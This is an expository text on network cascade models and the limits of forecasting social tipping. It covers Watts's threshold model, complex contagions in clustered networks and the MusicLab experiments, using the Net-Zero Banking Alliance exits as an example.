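Finally, anyone in these experiments could meet anyone else in the group. When Centola and colleagues simulated random networks in which each person had only ten contacts, the critical share fell slightly but stayed above 20%. But real contacts are seldom random, and people's friends tend to know one another.

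## Watts's model of cascades on networks

Granovetter's rioters could see the whole crowd, but people usually see only what a few others are doing. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each member of a population a few others to watch and worked out when one member's change could spread to almost everyone. He wanted to explain why a system can withstand many shocks and then collapse after one that looked no different. His examples ranged from fashions to the power failure that spread across the western United States in August 1996. He thought the model could also apply to political coalitions and treaties, because once a coalition or treaty exists, the remaining decision is whether to join.

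### The model step by step

Watts called the members of the network nodes and the others that a node watches its neighbours. Every node is either off or on. The model then runs as follows:

1. Link the nodes at random. Let p(k) be the share of nodes with k neighbours, and z the average number of neighbours.
2. Give each node a threshold, which is the share of its neighbours that must be on before it switches on too.
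3. Switch on one node chosen at random.
4. Let the others respond, in random order, until no more of them switch. A node that has switched on stays on.

The resulting chain of switches is a cascade. A global cascade is one that reaches a sizeable share of the whole network.

Because the threshold is a share, a node with few neighbours is easier to switch. Suppose a bank will leave an alliance once 18% of the rivals it watches have left. If it watches five rivals, one exit is 20% of them, so the bank leaves. With six rivals, one exit is less than 17%, so it waits for a second. Watts called a node vulnerable if a single neighbour can switch it, which means it has at most 1/threshold neighbours. He called all other nodes stable.

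### The cascade condition

Early in a cascade on a large, sparse network, hardly any node has two neighbours that are on. The cascade must therefore spread first among vulnerable nodes, and it can become global only if enough of them are linked to one another.

To see when this happens, follow a link from a node that is on to one of its neighbours. Well-connected nodes sit at the end of more links, so the chance that this neighbour has k neighbours of its own is k × p(k)/z. Let v(k) be the share of such nodes that are vulnerable. If the neighbour is vulnerable, it switches on and exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. Adding this up over all values of k gives the average number of new nodes exposed for each node exposed before, which is the loop gain again. A global cascade is possible if the gain exceeds 1, or equivalently if

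Σ k(k − 1) × v(k) × p(k) > z

This condition, called the cascade condition, can fail because nodes have too few neighbours, so there are not enough links for the cascade to spread, or because they have so many that one neighbour is too small a share to switch them. Global cascades are possible only between these extremes, in a range called the cascade window.

Watts worked this out for a network in which every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link and every node has the same threshold. The number of neighbours then follows a Poisson distribution, for which k(k − 1) × p(k) equals z² × p(k − 2). With a threshold of 0.18, nodes with up to five neighbours are vulnerable, so the sum is z² times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is 3 or less. Writing Q(4, z) for that probability, the edges of the window are where

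z × Q(4, z) = 1

The solutions are about 1.02 and 5.76. Repeating the calculation for other thresholds gives:

| Threshold | Most neighbours a vulnerable node can have | Cascade window (values of z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 | 1.00 to 7.48 |
| 0.18 | 5 | 1.02 to 5.76 |
| 0.21 | 4 | 1.11 to 3.86 |
| above 0.25 | 3 or fewer | none |

(The cut-off at 0.25 is unrelated to the 25% in Centola and colleagues' experiment. It is a share of one node's neighbours, whereas theirs is a share of the whole population.)

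A network with z = 5 is inside the window if the threshold is 0.18, where the gain is 1.33, but outside it if the threshold is 0.21, where the gain is 0.62. Inside the window, a starting node sets off a global cascade if it belongs to the largest cluster of vulnerable nodes or is next to it. Watts's equations imply that about 70% of nodes qualify when z = 5 and the threshold is 0.18. A forecaster who measured the threshold as 0.18 would therefore expect most single shocks to spread through almost the entire network, while one who measured it as 0.21 would expect none to.

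An even smaller error can matter. Because neighbours come in whole numbers, any threshold from just over 0.167 to 0.20 gives the same window. But at 0.201, a node with five neighbours is no longer vulnerable, and global cascades can no longer occur in the network with z = 5. A forecaster who estimated the threshold at 0.19, give or take 0.02, could not tell whether that network was susceptible.

### Why past cascades warn at one edge and not the other

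Watts found that cascades behave differently at the two edges of the window. Near the lower edge, at z = 1.05, most nodes are vulnerable, and a cascade stops when it runs out of links. Cascade sizes follow a power law in which the number of cascades that reach at least s nodes falls in proportion to 1/√s. If 100 cascades had each reached at least 10 nodes, about 32 of them should have reached at least 100. Someone who had recorded the small and medium-sized cascades could therefore estimate how often large ones would occur. Even the largest would be modest, because the biggest connected part of a very large network at this z contains only about 9% of its nodes.

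Near the upper edge, most nodes are stable and most cascades stop immediately. Watts ran 1,000 trials with z = 6.14. The frequency of small cascades fell exponentially with size, but one cascade spread to the whole network. None were of intermediate size, so the distribution was bimodal. A curve fitted to the other 999 trials would have implied a practically zero chance of a global cascade. Nothing about the shock that caused the global cascade would have distinguished it beforehand from the other shocks.

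A long record without a global cascade is weak evidence that such a network is safe. If each shock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a global cascade, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 shocks will produce none. To judge the risk, a forecaster would need to know how the network is connected, or at least which boundary of the cascade window it is near. Watts lacked the data on cascade sizes needed to show which kind of distribution real systems have.

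How long cascades last also doesn't show which edge a network is near, because the average duration rises steeply at both. Near either edge the gain is close to 1, so each round of switching is about as large as the one before, and the cascade neither dies quickly nor takes off. A slow cascade could therefore mean that a network has barely enough links, or almost too many. Duration in the model is also counted in rounds rather than days or months. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) points out that Watts's criterion for a global cascade does not involve time, although real adoption takes time.

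### Finite networks

Watts's one global cascade occurred at z = 6.14, outside the theoretical window, which ends at 5.76. The theory describes infinite networks, and finite ones can tip slightly beyond the window's upper edge. Whitney simulated thousands of cascades in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* to find out how. He found that, for the threshold in Watts's example, cascades could still take over finite networks up to a z of about 6.5.

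At z = 6.4, vulnerable nodes made up about 37% of all nodes, but they were scattered in small clusters. In the networks Watts studied most closely, nearly half of the vulnerable nodes had no vulnerable neighbour. A cascade could escape from a cluster when two of its nodes shared a stable neighbour that needed exactly two active neighbours to switch on. Once that neighbour switched on, it sometimes activated a vulnerable node in another cluster. If this happened often enough in the first few rounds, the cascade spread through the whole network.

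Whitney also found that once the stable nodes switching in a single round outnumbered the vulnerable ones, the cascade always took over the network. This would help with prediction after a cascade starts, but an observer would have to know which new adopters had needed only one adopting neighbour.

Predicting which networks could tip was harder. Networks with the same size and the same z differed greatly in the number of these bridging arrangements and the size of their largest vulnerable cluster. Whitney concluded that averages were unlikely to show which networks were susceptible. Near the edge of the range where cascades can occur, a forecaster who knows z and the threshold exactly may still be unable to tell whether a network can tip, just as knowing the average threshold was not enough to predict what Granovetter's crowds would do.

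### Well-connected triggers

In the model, near either edge of the window, a node's chance of triggering a global cascade is proportional to its number of neighbours. In a random network of 10,000 nodes, the best-connected node will typically have about 7 neighbours at the lower edge, where the average is 1, and about 17 at the upper edge, where the average is nearly 6. It is therefore about seven times as likely as an average node to trigger a global cascade at the lower edge, but only three times as likely at the upper edge. A forecaster who watched only the best-connected nodes would usually miss the trigger near the upper edge, because ordinary nodes are so much more common.

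In later simulations, reported in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) found that under most conditions a critical mass of easily influenced people drove large cascades, rather than a few highly influential ones. This fits Ormerod and Evans's finding that thresholds predict a cascade's size better than connections do. Even in Ormerod and Evans's networks with a few very large hubs, knowing how many neighbours the best-connected of the starting nodes had did not improve the predictions.

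### Varied thresholds

As in Granovetter's crowd, differences between thresholds make a global cascade easier to start. When Watts replaced the single threshold with a normal distribution, the window grew as the spread increased. This effect can be larger than the measurement error described above. If the average threshold is 0.21 and z = 5, a spread of 0.05 raises the gain from 0.62 to about 1.13, which moves the network back inside the window. A forecaster who knew the exact average but ignored the spread would wrongly conclude that the network was safe from global cascades.

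Differences in the number of neighbours had the opposite effect. When a few nodes had very many neighbours and most had few, the window shrank. A node that is vulnerable because of its low threshold can still have many neighbours to pass the change on to, whereas a node that is vulnerable only because it has few neighbours can pass the change to only a few others.

Wide variation in thresholds may also make tipping less sudden. *Influence of initiators on the tipping point in the extended Watts model* (2024) describes earlier work in which thresholds followed a normal distribution. When the standard deviation was large, the expected cascade size rose smoothly with the number of initially active nodes, instead of jumping at a critical number. A population with varied thresholds can therefore be susceptible to large cascades without having a sharp tipping point.

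### What a larger first group can do

Watts's condition assumes that the first group, or seed, is tiny. Gleeson and Cahalane dropped this assumption in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (2007) and found that whether global cascades were possible was sensitive to the seed's size. They also showed that the change at the lower edge, usually gradual, can be a jump, so the more reassuring lesson about past cascades at that edge doesn't always hold.

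Nishioka and Hasegawa (2021), in *Cascading Behavior of an Extended Watts Model on Networks*, give the condition in a form that shows its connection with Granovetter's curve. Let r be the chance that a node's neighbour is on. While r is small, its value in the next round is approximately

r(t + 1) = C₀ + C₁ × r(t) + C₂ × r(t)²

Here C₀ is the direct effect of the seed, C₁ is the gain, and C₂ measures the extra effect of having two neighbours that are on. A global cascade occurs if C₁ is above 1, which is essentially Watts's condition. It also occurs if

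(C₁ − 1)² < 4 × C₀ × C₂

In that case, the seed has raised the curve above the diagonal, so r keeps growing even though the gain was below 1 at the start. A larger seed therefore widens the window. Nishioka and Hasegawa found that the window also widens if the seed's members are more persuasive than other nodes.

Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule*, measured how large a seed was needed to tip networks of 4,500 nodes that a single node could not tip. With z = 8, a seed of about 32 nodes sometimes tipped the network when the threshold was 0.18, but it took about 121 when the threshold was 0.21. With z = 11.5, the numbers were about 90 and 215. Cascades usually went from almost certain failure to almost certain success within about 10% of these values. The critical seed size rose in proportion to the size of the network, and was between 0.7%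 and 4.8% of the nodes in these four cases.

Whether a population is susceptible therefore depends on the size of the trigger. If every member of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had watched all the others equally, one exit would have been less than 1% of the members each bank watched, and six exits about 4%. Six exits would have been enough to make a bank with a 3% threshold leave, but one would not. In practice, banks probably watch a few close rivals more than the rest, and outsiders don't know which ones.

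In Whitney's simulations, seeds close to the critical size produced the least predictable cascades. The number of nodes that switched in each round fell at first and hovered near zero. Most of these cascades then ended, but a few suddenly grew and spread through the network. Two seeds of the same size in the same network could have opposite results, and both successful and failed cascades varied widely in duration.

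Whitney suggested that a cascade that seems to be dying can still be adding to the nodes that will switch once one more neighbour does, and that it revives if there are enough of them. If each newly switched node has six links to nodes that are still off, the cascade will grow once more than a sixth of the network is in this state. An observer who counts only switched nodes would miss this growing group and think the cascade was almost dead.

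### The timing of contacts

In Watts's model, all of a node's neighbours can influence it at any time, but people meet or write to one another at particular moments and may forget what they saw. In *A temporal network version of Watts's cascade model*, Karimi and Holme (2021) let nodes respond only to recent contacts. They simulated cascades on six records of real contacts, including university emails, messages on a dating site and face-to-face meetings at a conference.

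The effect of a longer memory depended on whether nodes responded to the share or the number of adopters they had recently met. When a node adopted once half of its recent contacts were adopters, a longer memory made cascades smaller, because each adopter was a smaller share of the contacts it remembered. A longer memory generally made cascades larger when a node needed to meet three adopters, however many others it met. A forecaster who doesn't know which rule people follow could get the direction of the effect wrong.

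Contacts also tend to come in bursts separated by long gaps. Karimi and Holme compared the real records with copies whose times they had shuffled. The real timing mostly reduced cascades under the first rule and increased them under the second. Bursts have mixed effects on simpler kinds of spreading too. *Dynamics of cascades on burstiness-controlled temporal networks* (2020) cites studies in which bursts slowed epidemics and another in which bursts sped them up.

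### Whether a share is the right measure

Watts chose a fraction rather than a count because he thought each signal matters less when someone receives many. This is hard to check in people, but Baumann and Starnini (2026) could check it in AI agents in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of numbers to measure the response directly.

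Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the fraction and the number of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent almost never did, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on which post it was. Predictions based on the fraction alone usually underestimated the seed a post needed to take off. When Baumann and Starnini used both the fraction and the number, the theory predicted fairly accurately how large a seed each post needed to reach half of a 1,000-agent network.

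One result also supports Watts's condition. On a sparse network, only one of the four posts jumped from a small seed to most of the agents. An agent with three contacts would share that post 82% of the time after seeing one of them share it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. This suggests that the theory works well when someone has measured the responses in the right context. But unlike people, these agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the researchers could question them as often as they liked.

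### What the model leaves out

Random networks contain few groups of mutual friends, but such groups matter a lot when people need to see several adopters before they act. In Watts's model, thresholds stay fixed, and outside events don't affect anyone after the first shock. *Service adoption spreading in online social networks* (2017) adds people who adopt independently at different times and people who never adopt. A forecaster needs to know about both, because independent adopters can keep a weak cascade going and people who never adopt can limit how far a strong one spreads.

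In Watts's model, nodes also never switch off once they are on, so the model assumes persistence, one of the three properties that define a tipping point, and cannot be used to predict whether a change will last. *Persistent Threshold Dynamics with Recovery in Complex Networks* (2019) lets nodes recover and adds new triggers over time. A network that resists any single small trigger may still be at risk if new triggers arrive faster than nodes recover, because the nodes that are on at the same time can add up to a large seed. Forecasting a run of exits from an alliance that banks could rejoin would therefore require knowing how quickly they return as well as how easily they leave.

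## Why behaviour that needs several contacts spreads differently through clustered networks

In Watts's model, a behaviour that starts with a few people on a large random network does not spread far if nobody adopts it on a single neighbour's example. On a clustered network, where people's friends know one another, such a behaviour can still reach everyone.

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call something a simple contagion if contact with one adopter can be enough for it to spread to a person, and a complex contagion if the person needs contact with at least two different adopters, however often they meet each one. A cold is a simple contagion because a person can catch it from a single sick colleague, even if that takes several meetings.

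Centola and Macy (2007) give four reasons why someone might wait for more than one adopter. The behaviour may bring losses or risks for those who go first and benefit them only once others join, as in a strike. It may lack credibility, which is why doctors hesitated over medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. It may lack legitimacy, so the first person to wear a daring fashion risks being shunned. Emotions can also build up among people who are gathered together.

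### A ring of a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring, numbered in order, and each knows the two nearest people on either side. Each person adopts a behaviour once two of their contacts have. Persons 1 and 2 start. Persons 3 and 1,000 each know both of them, so they adopt in the first round, and persons 4 and 999 adopt in the second. Two more people adopt in each round, so everyone has adopted after 499 rounds.

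Now suppose person 20 loses touch with person 22 and befriends person 500 instead. Persons 22 and 23 then each have only one adopting contact, person 21, so the spread stops there. Person 500 also has only one adopting contact and doesn't adopt either. The behaviour can still travel the other way round the ring, but that takes nearly twice as long. If person 981 also swaps person 979 for person 400, that route closes too. Changing these two ties out of 2,000 stops the behaviour at 42 people, when it would otherwise have reached everyone.

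If one contact had been enough, the behaviour would have taken 250 rounds to reach everyone in the original ring. The new tie between persons 20 and 500 would have cut this to about 130, so the same change in the network that blocks a complex contagion speeds up a simple one.

A complex contagion can jump across the ring only if several long ties land close together. With a threshold of two, it takes two ties to convert one distant person and a third to reach one of that person's neighbours, who then has two adopting contacts. Centola and Macy call the number of ties between two neighbourhoods the width of the bridge. If a is the number of adopters each person needs to see, the bridge must have a width of at least

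a(a + 1)/2

This gives 1 for a simple contagion, 3 for a threshold of two and 6 for a threshold of three. In the ring above, the bridges between adjacent neighbourhoods are exactly three ties wide, so losing any tie breaks the chain. If each person had ten contacts, the bridges would be 15 ties wide, and some of the spare ties could become useful shortcuts.

To test this on a less fragile network, Centola and Macy simulated 40,000 people on a grid with eight neighbours each. With a threshold of two, replacing a modest share of ties with random ones made the behaviour spread faster, but cascades abruptly began to fail once about 10% of ties were random. With a threshold of three, the limit was about 3%. Every cascade reached either at least 99% of the population or less than 1%, so near the limit a small error in measuring the share of random ties could make a forecast completely wrong.

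Wide bridges often follow geography, because neighbours tend to know one another's neighbours, but they don't have to. A later chapter, *Complex contagions* (2022), points out that sites like Facebook can link distant groups through many ties. A forecaster therefore can't infer the width of a bridge from geography alone.

### The health-forum experiment

Centola tested the theory on people in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 participants from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". The behaviour he studied was registering for a new health forum, which nobody outside the experiment could see. Participants could not contact their buddies, but they received an email whenever one registered.

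The trial used six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each network. In one network of each pair, a person's buddies shared buddies with one another. In the other, Centola shuffled the ties at random but kept each person's number of buddies the same. One starting member in each network sent the first invitations, and the trial ran for three weeks.

On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second buddy had done so than after only one. A third buddy's registration had a smaller additional effect, and further ones had no detectable effect, perhaps because few people received that many signals.

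Centola assigned people to networks at random, so the network structure must have caused the difference. But the random networks did not behave like the broken ring. If everyone had strictly needed two buddies, one starting member could hardly have led anyone else to register. Yet more than a third of the people in the random networks registered, so many of them must have done so after a single signal.

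### What occasional early adopters change

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) start from this in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*. They kept the threshold of two, but gave a person with only one adopting contact a small probability q of adopting in each round. They then compared the clustered ring with one in which each person keeps ties to their two immediate neighbours and the other ties go to random people.

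On the second ring, the behaviour at first creeps along from neighbour to neighbour through these rare early adoptions. Once it has produced an unbroken run of adopters, their random ties begin to coincide. In a ring of n people, a run of roughly √n adopters is long enough for two of its random ties to be likely to lead to the same distant person. That person now has two adopting contacts and adopts, and a new run can begin there. The total time grows roughly in proportion to

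√n / q

On the clustered ring, the time a behaviour takes to spread grows in proportion to the population size, n. A population four times as large therefore takes four times as long, but only about twice as long on the ring with random ties.

Random ties can speed up spread even when people rarely adopt a behaviour after one contact. In Eckles and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 people, they did so once the chance of adopting after one contact exceeded 0.74% per round. A lower chance is enough in larger populations. Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on real networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from American colleges on Facebook. With a 5% chance of adopting after one contact, replacing 10% of the ties with random ones shortened the average time to reach 90% of people in all five sets of networks. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped up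 the spread more than adding 25% more ties between friends of friends.

Centola and Macy had also tried noisy thresholds, and found that long ties still hindered the spread. Eckles and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what happens after adoption. In Centola and Macy's simulations, people reconsidered every round, so someone who had adopted because of a single contact soon dropped the behaviour. In the later simulations, adopters never or rarely reverted, which fits a purchase or a bank's exit from an alliance better than attendance at weekly protests.

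### Reach against reinforcement

Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, looked for the conditions under which each side is right. In their model, each contact with an adopter persuades a person with probability p₁ until the person has met enough different adopters, and with a higher probability p₂ after that. Adopters influence others for T rounds and then stop. Clustered ties expose fewer people to the behaviour than random ties do, but those people are more likely to meet several adopters.

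For a random network in which everyone has k contacts, their condition for wide spread amounts to a loop gain above 1. As in Watts's model, each new adopter exposes k − 1 others, so the gain is

(k − 1) × [1 − (1 − p₁)ᵀ]

With six contacts and p₁ = 10%, the gain is 0.5 if adopters are influential for one round, so the behaviour dies out. If they are influential for five rounds, the gain is about 2 and the behaviour spreads. The stronger effect of several adopters, p₂, doesn't appear in the formula because few people on a random network see several adopters early on.

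Wan and colleagues compared the final spread on clustered and random networks across the possible values of p₁ and p₂. Final spread was at least five percentage points higher on clustered networks in no more than 22% of combinations, even with the most favourable settings for the rest of the model. In most other cases, the behaviour either hardly spread on either network or spread equally far on both, usually faster on the random one. Clustering noticeably increased the final spread only when p₂ was at least about 1.9 times p₁, and the empirical studies they cite rarely find ratios above two.

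The 22% is a share of the model's possible settings, not of real behaviours. But the model explains how Centola could get his result. His participants had few contacts, and an email invitation probably loses its influence quickly, both of which favour spread through clusters.

### One map, opposite forecasts

For the ring, the forecasts compare as follows:

| How people respond | Clustered ring | Ring with many random ties |
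|---|---|---|
| One contact is enough | Reaches everyone, slowly | Reaches everyone, fast |
| Always need two contacts | Reaches everyone, slowly | Usually stops early |
| Usually need two, occasionally adopt on one, and don't go back | Reaches everyone, slowly | Reaches everyone, faster if q is high enough |

Even with a perfect map of the ties between people, a forecaster who doesn't know how they respond to their contacts can't tell whether a behaviour will spread as a simple contagion, which needs only one contact, or a complex one, which needs several. Watching its early growth often doesn't help, because both kinds can produce an S-shaped adoption curve.

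People with two adopting friends would adopt more often than people with one even if the contagion were simple. If each friend independently has a 20% chance of persuading someone, at least one of two friends will succeed 36% of the time. Only a rate above 36% would suggest reinforcement. Even then, friends tend to resemble each other, so they may adopt together without influencing each other.

The order in which people adopt is better evidence. Well-connected people tend to catch a simple contagion early because they have more chances to meet an adopter. If people wait until a given share of their contacts have adopted, well-connected people tend to adopt late. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) uses this kind of correlation between when people adopt and their position in the network to classify a whole process.

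This requires a record of the whole network, which forecasters seldom have. Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, instead used only the adoption times of one person and that person's contacts. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, they tried to tell whether each adopter had followed a simple rule, followed a threshold rule or adopted spontaneously. Their best method was right 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

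That method was given the transmission probabilities and thresholds in advance, and its accuracy fell as the simulations became more realistic. Accuracy was also lowest when both kinds of contagion spread fast. In a simpler test with only two possible rules, accuracy under those conditions fell to about 55%, barely better than chance, because under either rule people adopted right after their first contact did. The fastest cascades are therefore the hardest to diagnose, and they also leave a forecaster the least time.

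### Spread across communities as a predictor

A forecaster might skip the diagnosis and check whether a behaviour has already spread beyond the group where it began. Colbaugh and Glass (2009) proposed in *Predictive Analysis for Social Diffusion* that early dispersion across communities, meaning groups with many ties inside and few between them, is a sign that a behaviour will spread widely. In their data, measures of this dispersion could predict success better than standard measures.

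Weng, Menczer and Ahn tested the idea on Twitter memes in 2013. According to *Case studies in network community detection* (2017), they found that a predictor using community information was much better at identifying which memes would go viral than random guessing or a predictor that ignored communities. Their measures included how many communities a meme reached early on and how evenly its first adopters were spread among them.

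Two other studies had similar results. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) studied memes on blogs and found that dispersion across communities was the most useful of four network measures, ahead of the number of posts and the rate of posting. *Scalable prediction of global online media news virality* (2018) found the same advantage for news stories, although it had to infer the communities from how quickly outlets responded to one another.

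These predictions are all made after a meme has begun to spread, and something else may explain both its early dispersion across communities and its later popularity. An unusually appealing meme, for example, would cross communities early and also become popular. Television can start a meme in many communities at once, and Li and colleagues (2018) warn in *Infectivity Enhances Prediction of Viral Cascades in Twitter* that outside media can greatly boost a hashtag.

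Early dispersion may also fail as an indicator for riskier behaviour. Sharing a meme carries little risk, so one contact is often enough. On the ring where everyone strictly needs two adopting contacts, two adjacent adopters would start a cascade but ten scattered far apart would persuade nobody, so early dispersion would be a bad sign.

### What a forecaster would need to know

A forecaster would need a map of ties that shows how many links connect each group to the next, because a single link may be enough to spread a rumour but not a strike. They would also need to know how many adopters people wait for before joining, how often people join after seeing fewer, how long adopters continue to influence others and whether they later abandon the behaviour.

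The rate at which people adopt with fewer contacts than they usually need is particularly hard to measure when it is low. In the ring of 1,000 people, the forecast changes when this rate is about 0.74% per round. Measuring a rate that small to within half a percentage point would take about 1,200 observations, each of a person who had exactly one adopting contact for one round. This precision may be unnecessary for everyday behaviour, since Eckles and colleagues cite studies in which people often adopted after one contact. It is reasonable to expect long ties to speed up the spread in such cases, though joining an illegal protest may be different.

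Leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance was hard to reverse, which favours spread through long ties. But outsiders could not tell whether a Canadian bank would leave after one American bank did or wait for several. Six American banks had already left by the time the large Canadian banks did, so the Canadian exits were consistent with either rule.

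## The MusicLab experiments on inherent unpredictability

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance collapsed only once, so nobody can check whether it would have collapsed again from the same starting point. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) illustrates this problem with Harry Potter. Eight publishers turned down the first book before it sold millions of copies. It may have been lucky early on, with readers then copying one another, or it may simply have been what people wanted. The sales figures fit both explanations. To test them, someone would have to rerun history several times from the day of publication and count how often the book succeeded.

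### Eight worlds and 48 songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment run on a website called MusicLab. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site popular with American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by bands that hardly anyone had heard of. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it and download it for free.

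The researchers assigned visitors at random. About a fifth joined an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every download count started at zero. The songs were the same in all eight worlds and the visitors were alike on average, so any large differences between the worlds had to come from chance and from how people responded to it.

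The researchers ran the experiment twice, with new visitors each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds. This made popularity much more prominent, and the chance that a visitor to one of the worlds would listen to the current most popular song rose from about 20% in the first experiment to almost 50% in the second.

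### How to measure unpredictability

A song's market share is its share of all downloads in a world. Salganik and colleagues defined its unpredictability, u, as the average difference between its market shares in two worlds, taken over every possible pair. Suppose a song wins 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in a second and 11% in a third. Then

u = (|2 − 5| + |2 − 11| + |5 − 11|) / 3 = (3 + 9 + 6) / 3 = 6 percentage points

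With eight worlds there are 28 pairs to compare. The unpredictability of the whole market is the average of u over the 48 songs.

Some of this difference would arise even if people ignored one another, because any two groups of 700 visitors contain different people. To measure this baseline, the researchers made the independent group twice as large as each world, then 1,000 times split it at random into halves and compared them. They attribute any unpredictability above the baseline to social influence, and call it inherent because learning more about the songs or the visitors would not remove it.

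In the first experiment, visitors to the eight worlds downloaded "This Upcoming Winter", a song by the band Ember Sky, 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 times (Salganik, 2008, *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*). On average, two worlds differed by about 13 downloads. If people had chosen independently at the same overall rate, the typical difference would have been 5 or 6.

### What happened to the songs

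Social influence made success more unequal. The table shows this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 when a single song gets all the downloads.

| Experiment | Independent group | Eight worlds |
|---|---|---|
| First (grid, random order) | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Second (ranked list) | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Influence also made success less predictable. In both experiments, songs' market shares differed more between worlds than between halves of the independent group. Unpredictability in the worlds was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, although Salganik and Watts note that the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The share of female visitors also rose from 36% to 74%, so the ranked list may not explain the whole increase.

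A song's appeal still affected its success. The researchers measured appeal by market share in the independent group, where participants could not follow one another's choices. The most appealing songs rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The songs' average ranks across the eight worlds had a correlation of 0.93 between the two experiments. A forecaster could therefore have predicted a song's average rank quite well, but outside the laboratory a forecaster has to predict what happens in a single world.

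Salganik and Watts also calculated how much a forecaster would gain from knowing every song's appeal. For a world in the second experiment, they added up the differences between the predicted and actual market shares of all 48 songs. Predicting the same share for every song gave a total error of 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 2. Using the shares from the independent group reduced the error by only 16%, to 0.65.

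Social influence accounts for only part of the other 84%. With groups of this size, random differences between samples would produce an error of about 0.2 even if nobody influenced anyone. The forecaster in this calculation also assumes that influence leaves each song's share unchanged. A forecaster who expected popular songs to pull further ahead would probably do better.

Salganik and colleagues warn that their market had no advertising, critics or media coverage, and that people could take part only once and could not discuss the songs. They expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets. Their figures are therefore poor estimates of how unpredictable hits are elsewhere, but the experiments show that identical starting conditions can lead to different winners.

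### A different group of listeners

Because most of the visitors had been American teenagers, Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people, recruited largely by emailing participants in an unrelated study. These people were older, more often male and more international, and they listened to twice as many songs each. There were only two worlds this time, plus an independent group. (In a fourth experiment, the researchers inverted the download counts to see whether false popularity could become real.)

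Influence again increased both inequality and unpredictability. Inequality in the worlds was about as high as in the second experiment, but unpredictability seemed lower, perhaps because people who sample more songs are less likely to miss a good one. The experiment had only two worlds, which gives one pair to compare, so this difference may not mean much.

The songs that did well in the new worlds were often different from those that had done well in the earlier ones. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two new worlds. Using market shares from one of the new worlds to predict those in the earlier worlds reduced the error by only 2% compared with assuming that all songs would do equally well. Using the earlier worlds to predict the new one increased the error by 3%.

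Salganik and Watts call these comparisons purely suggestive, but they are a reason to be cautious about forecasting from a single precedent, such as predicting one alliance's future from what happened to another. What happened to the earlier alliance reflects its members' preferences and chance, and both may be different the next time.

### Parallel worlds of political opinion

Opinions about public issues are closer to norms than songs are. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements. They chose unfamiliar issues on which people had few settled views, such as genetic information and robot lawyers. In eight worlds, participants could see which party's earlier participants had been more likely to agree, and in two others they could not.

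Without that information, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue. With it, the average gap between them more than doubled, but chance often determined which party was more likely to agree. On 13 of the 20 issues, it was not the same party in every world. In one world, a majority of Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character while most Republicans rejected it, and the opposite happened in four other worlds. Someone who saw only one of these worlds could easily have concluded that the division came from the parties' deeper values.

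A little early data greatly improved prediction. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted the final gap less well, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Using the first ten answers is prediction after onset, and it works because chance has already determined the direction of the gap.

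The advantage of early data depended on the strength of the influence. A second version weakened the influence by having participants compete for $100 by predicting which party would agree more, and by making them consider possible reasons before giving their own opinion. The correlation for the first ten answers fell to 0.42, while the gap in the worlds without influence became the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. A forecaster therefore has to judge how strongly people are influencing one another before deciding whether to rely on a survey of private opinions or on the first few public choices.

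### Whether the better option wins in the end

The MusicLab results may describe only an early phase if better options eventually overtake lucky ones. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) argues that mismatches between popularity and quality usually correct themselves. He points out that even if many people follow the crowd, substantial numbers may still choose what they think is best, and their choices can erode an undeserved lead. According to Macy and colleagues, his reanalysis of the MusicLab data found that the worlds were moving towards the independent group's results.

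He also ran an experiment with seven questions, most of them about taste, such as which of two pieces of art people preferred. In one world, he gave the less appealing answer a false head start of about 110 choices to 10 and then let 3,500 people choose. The more appealing answer still overtook it on every question.

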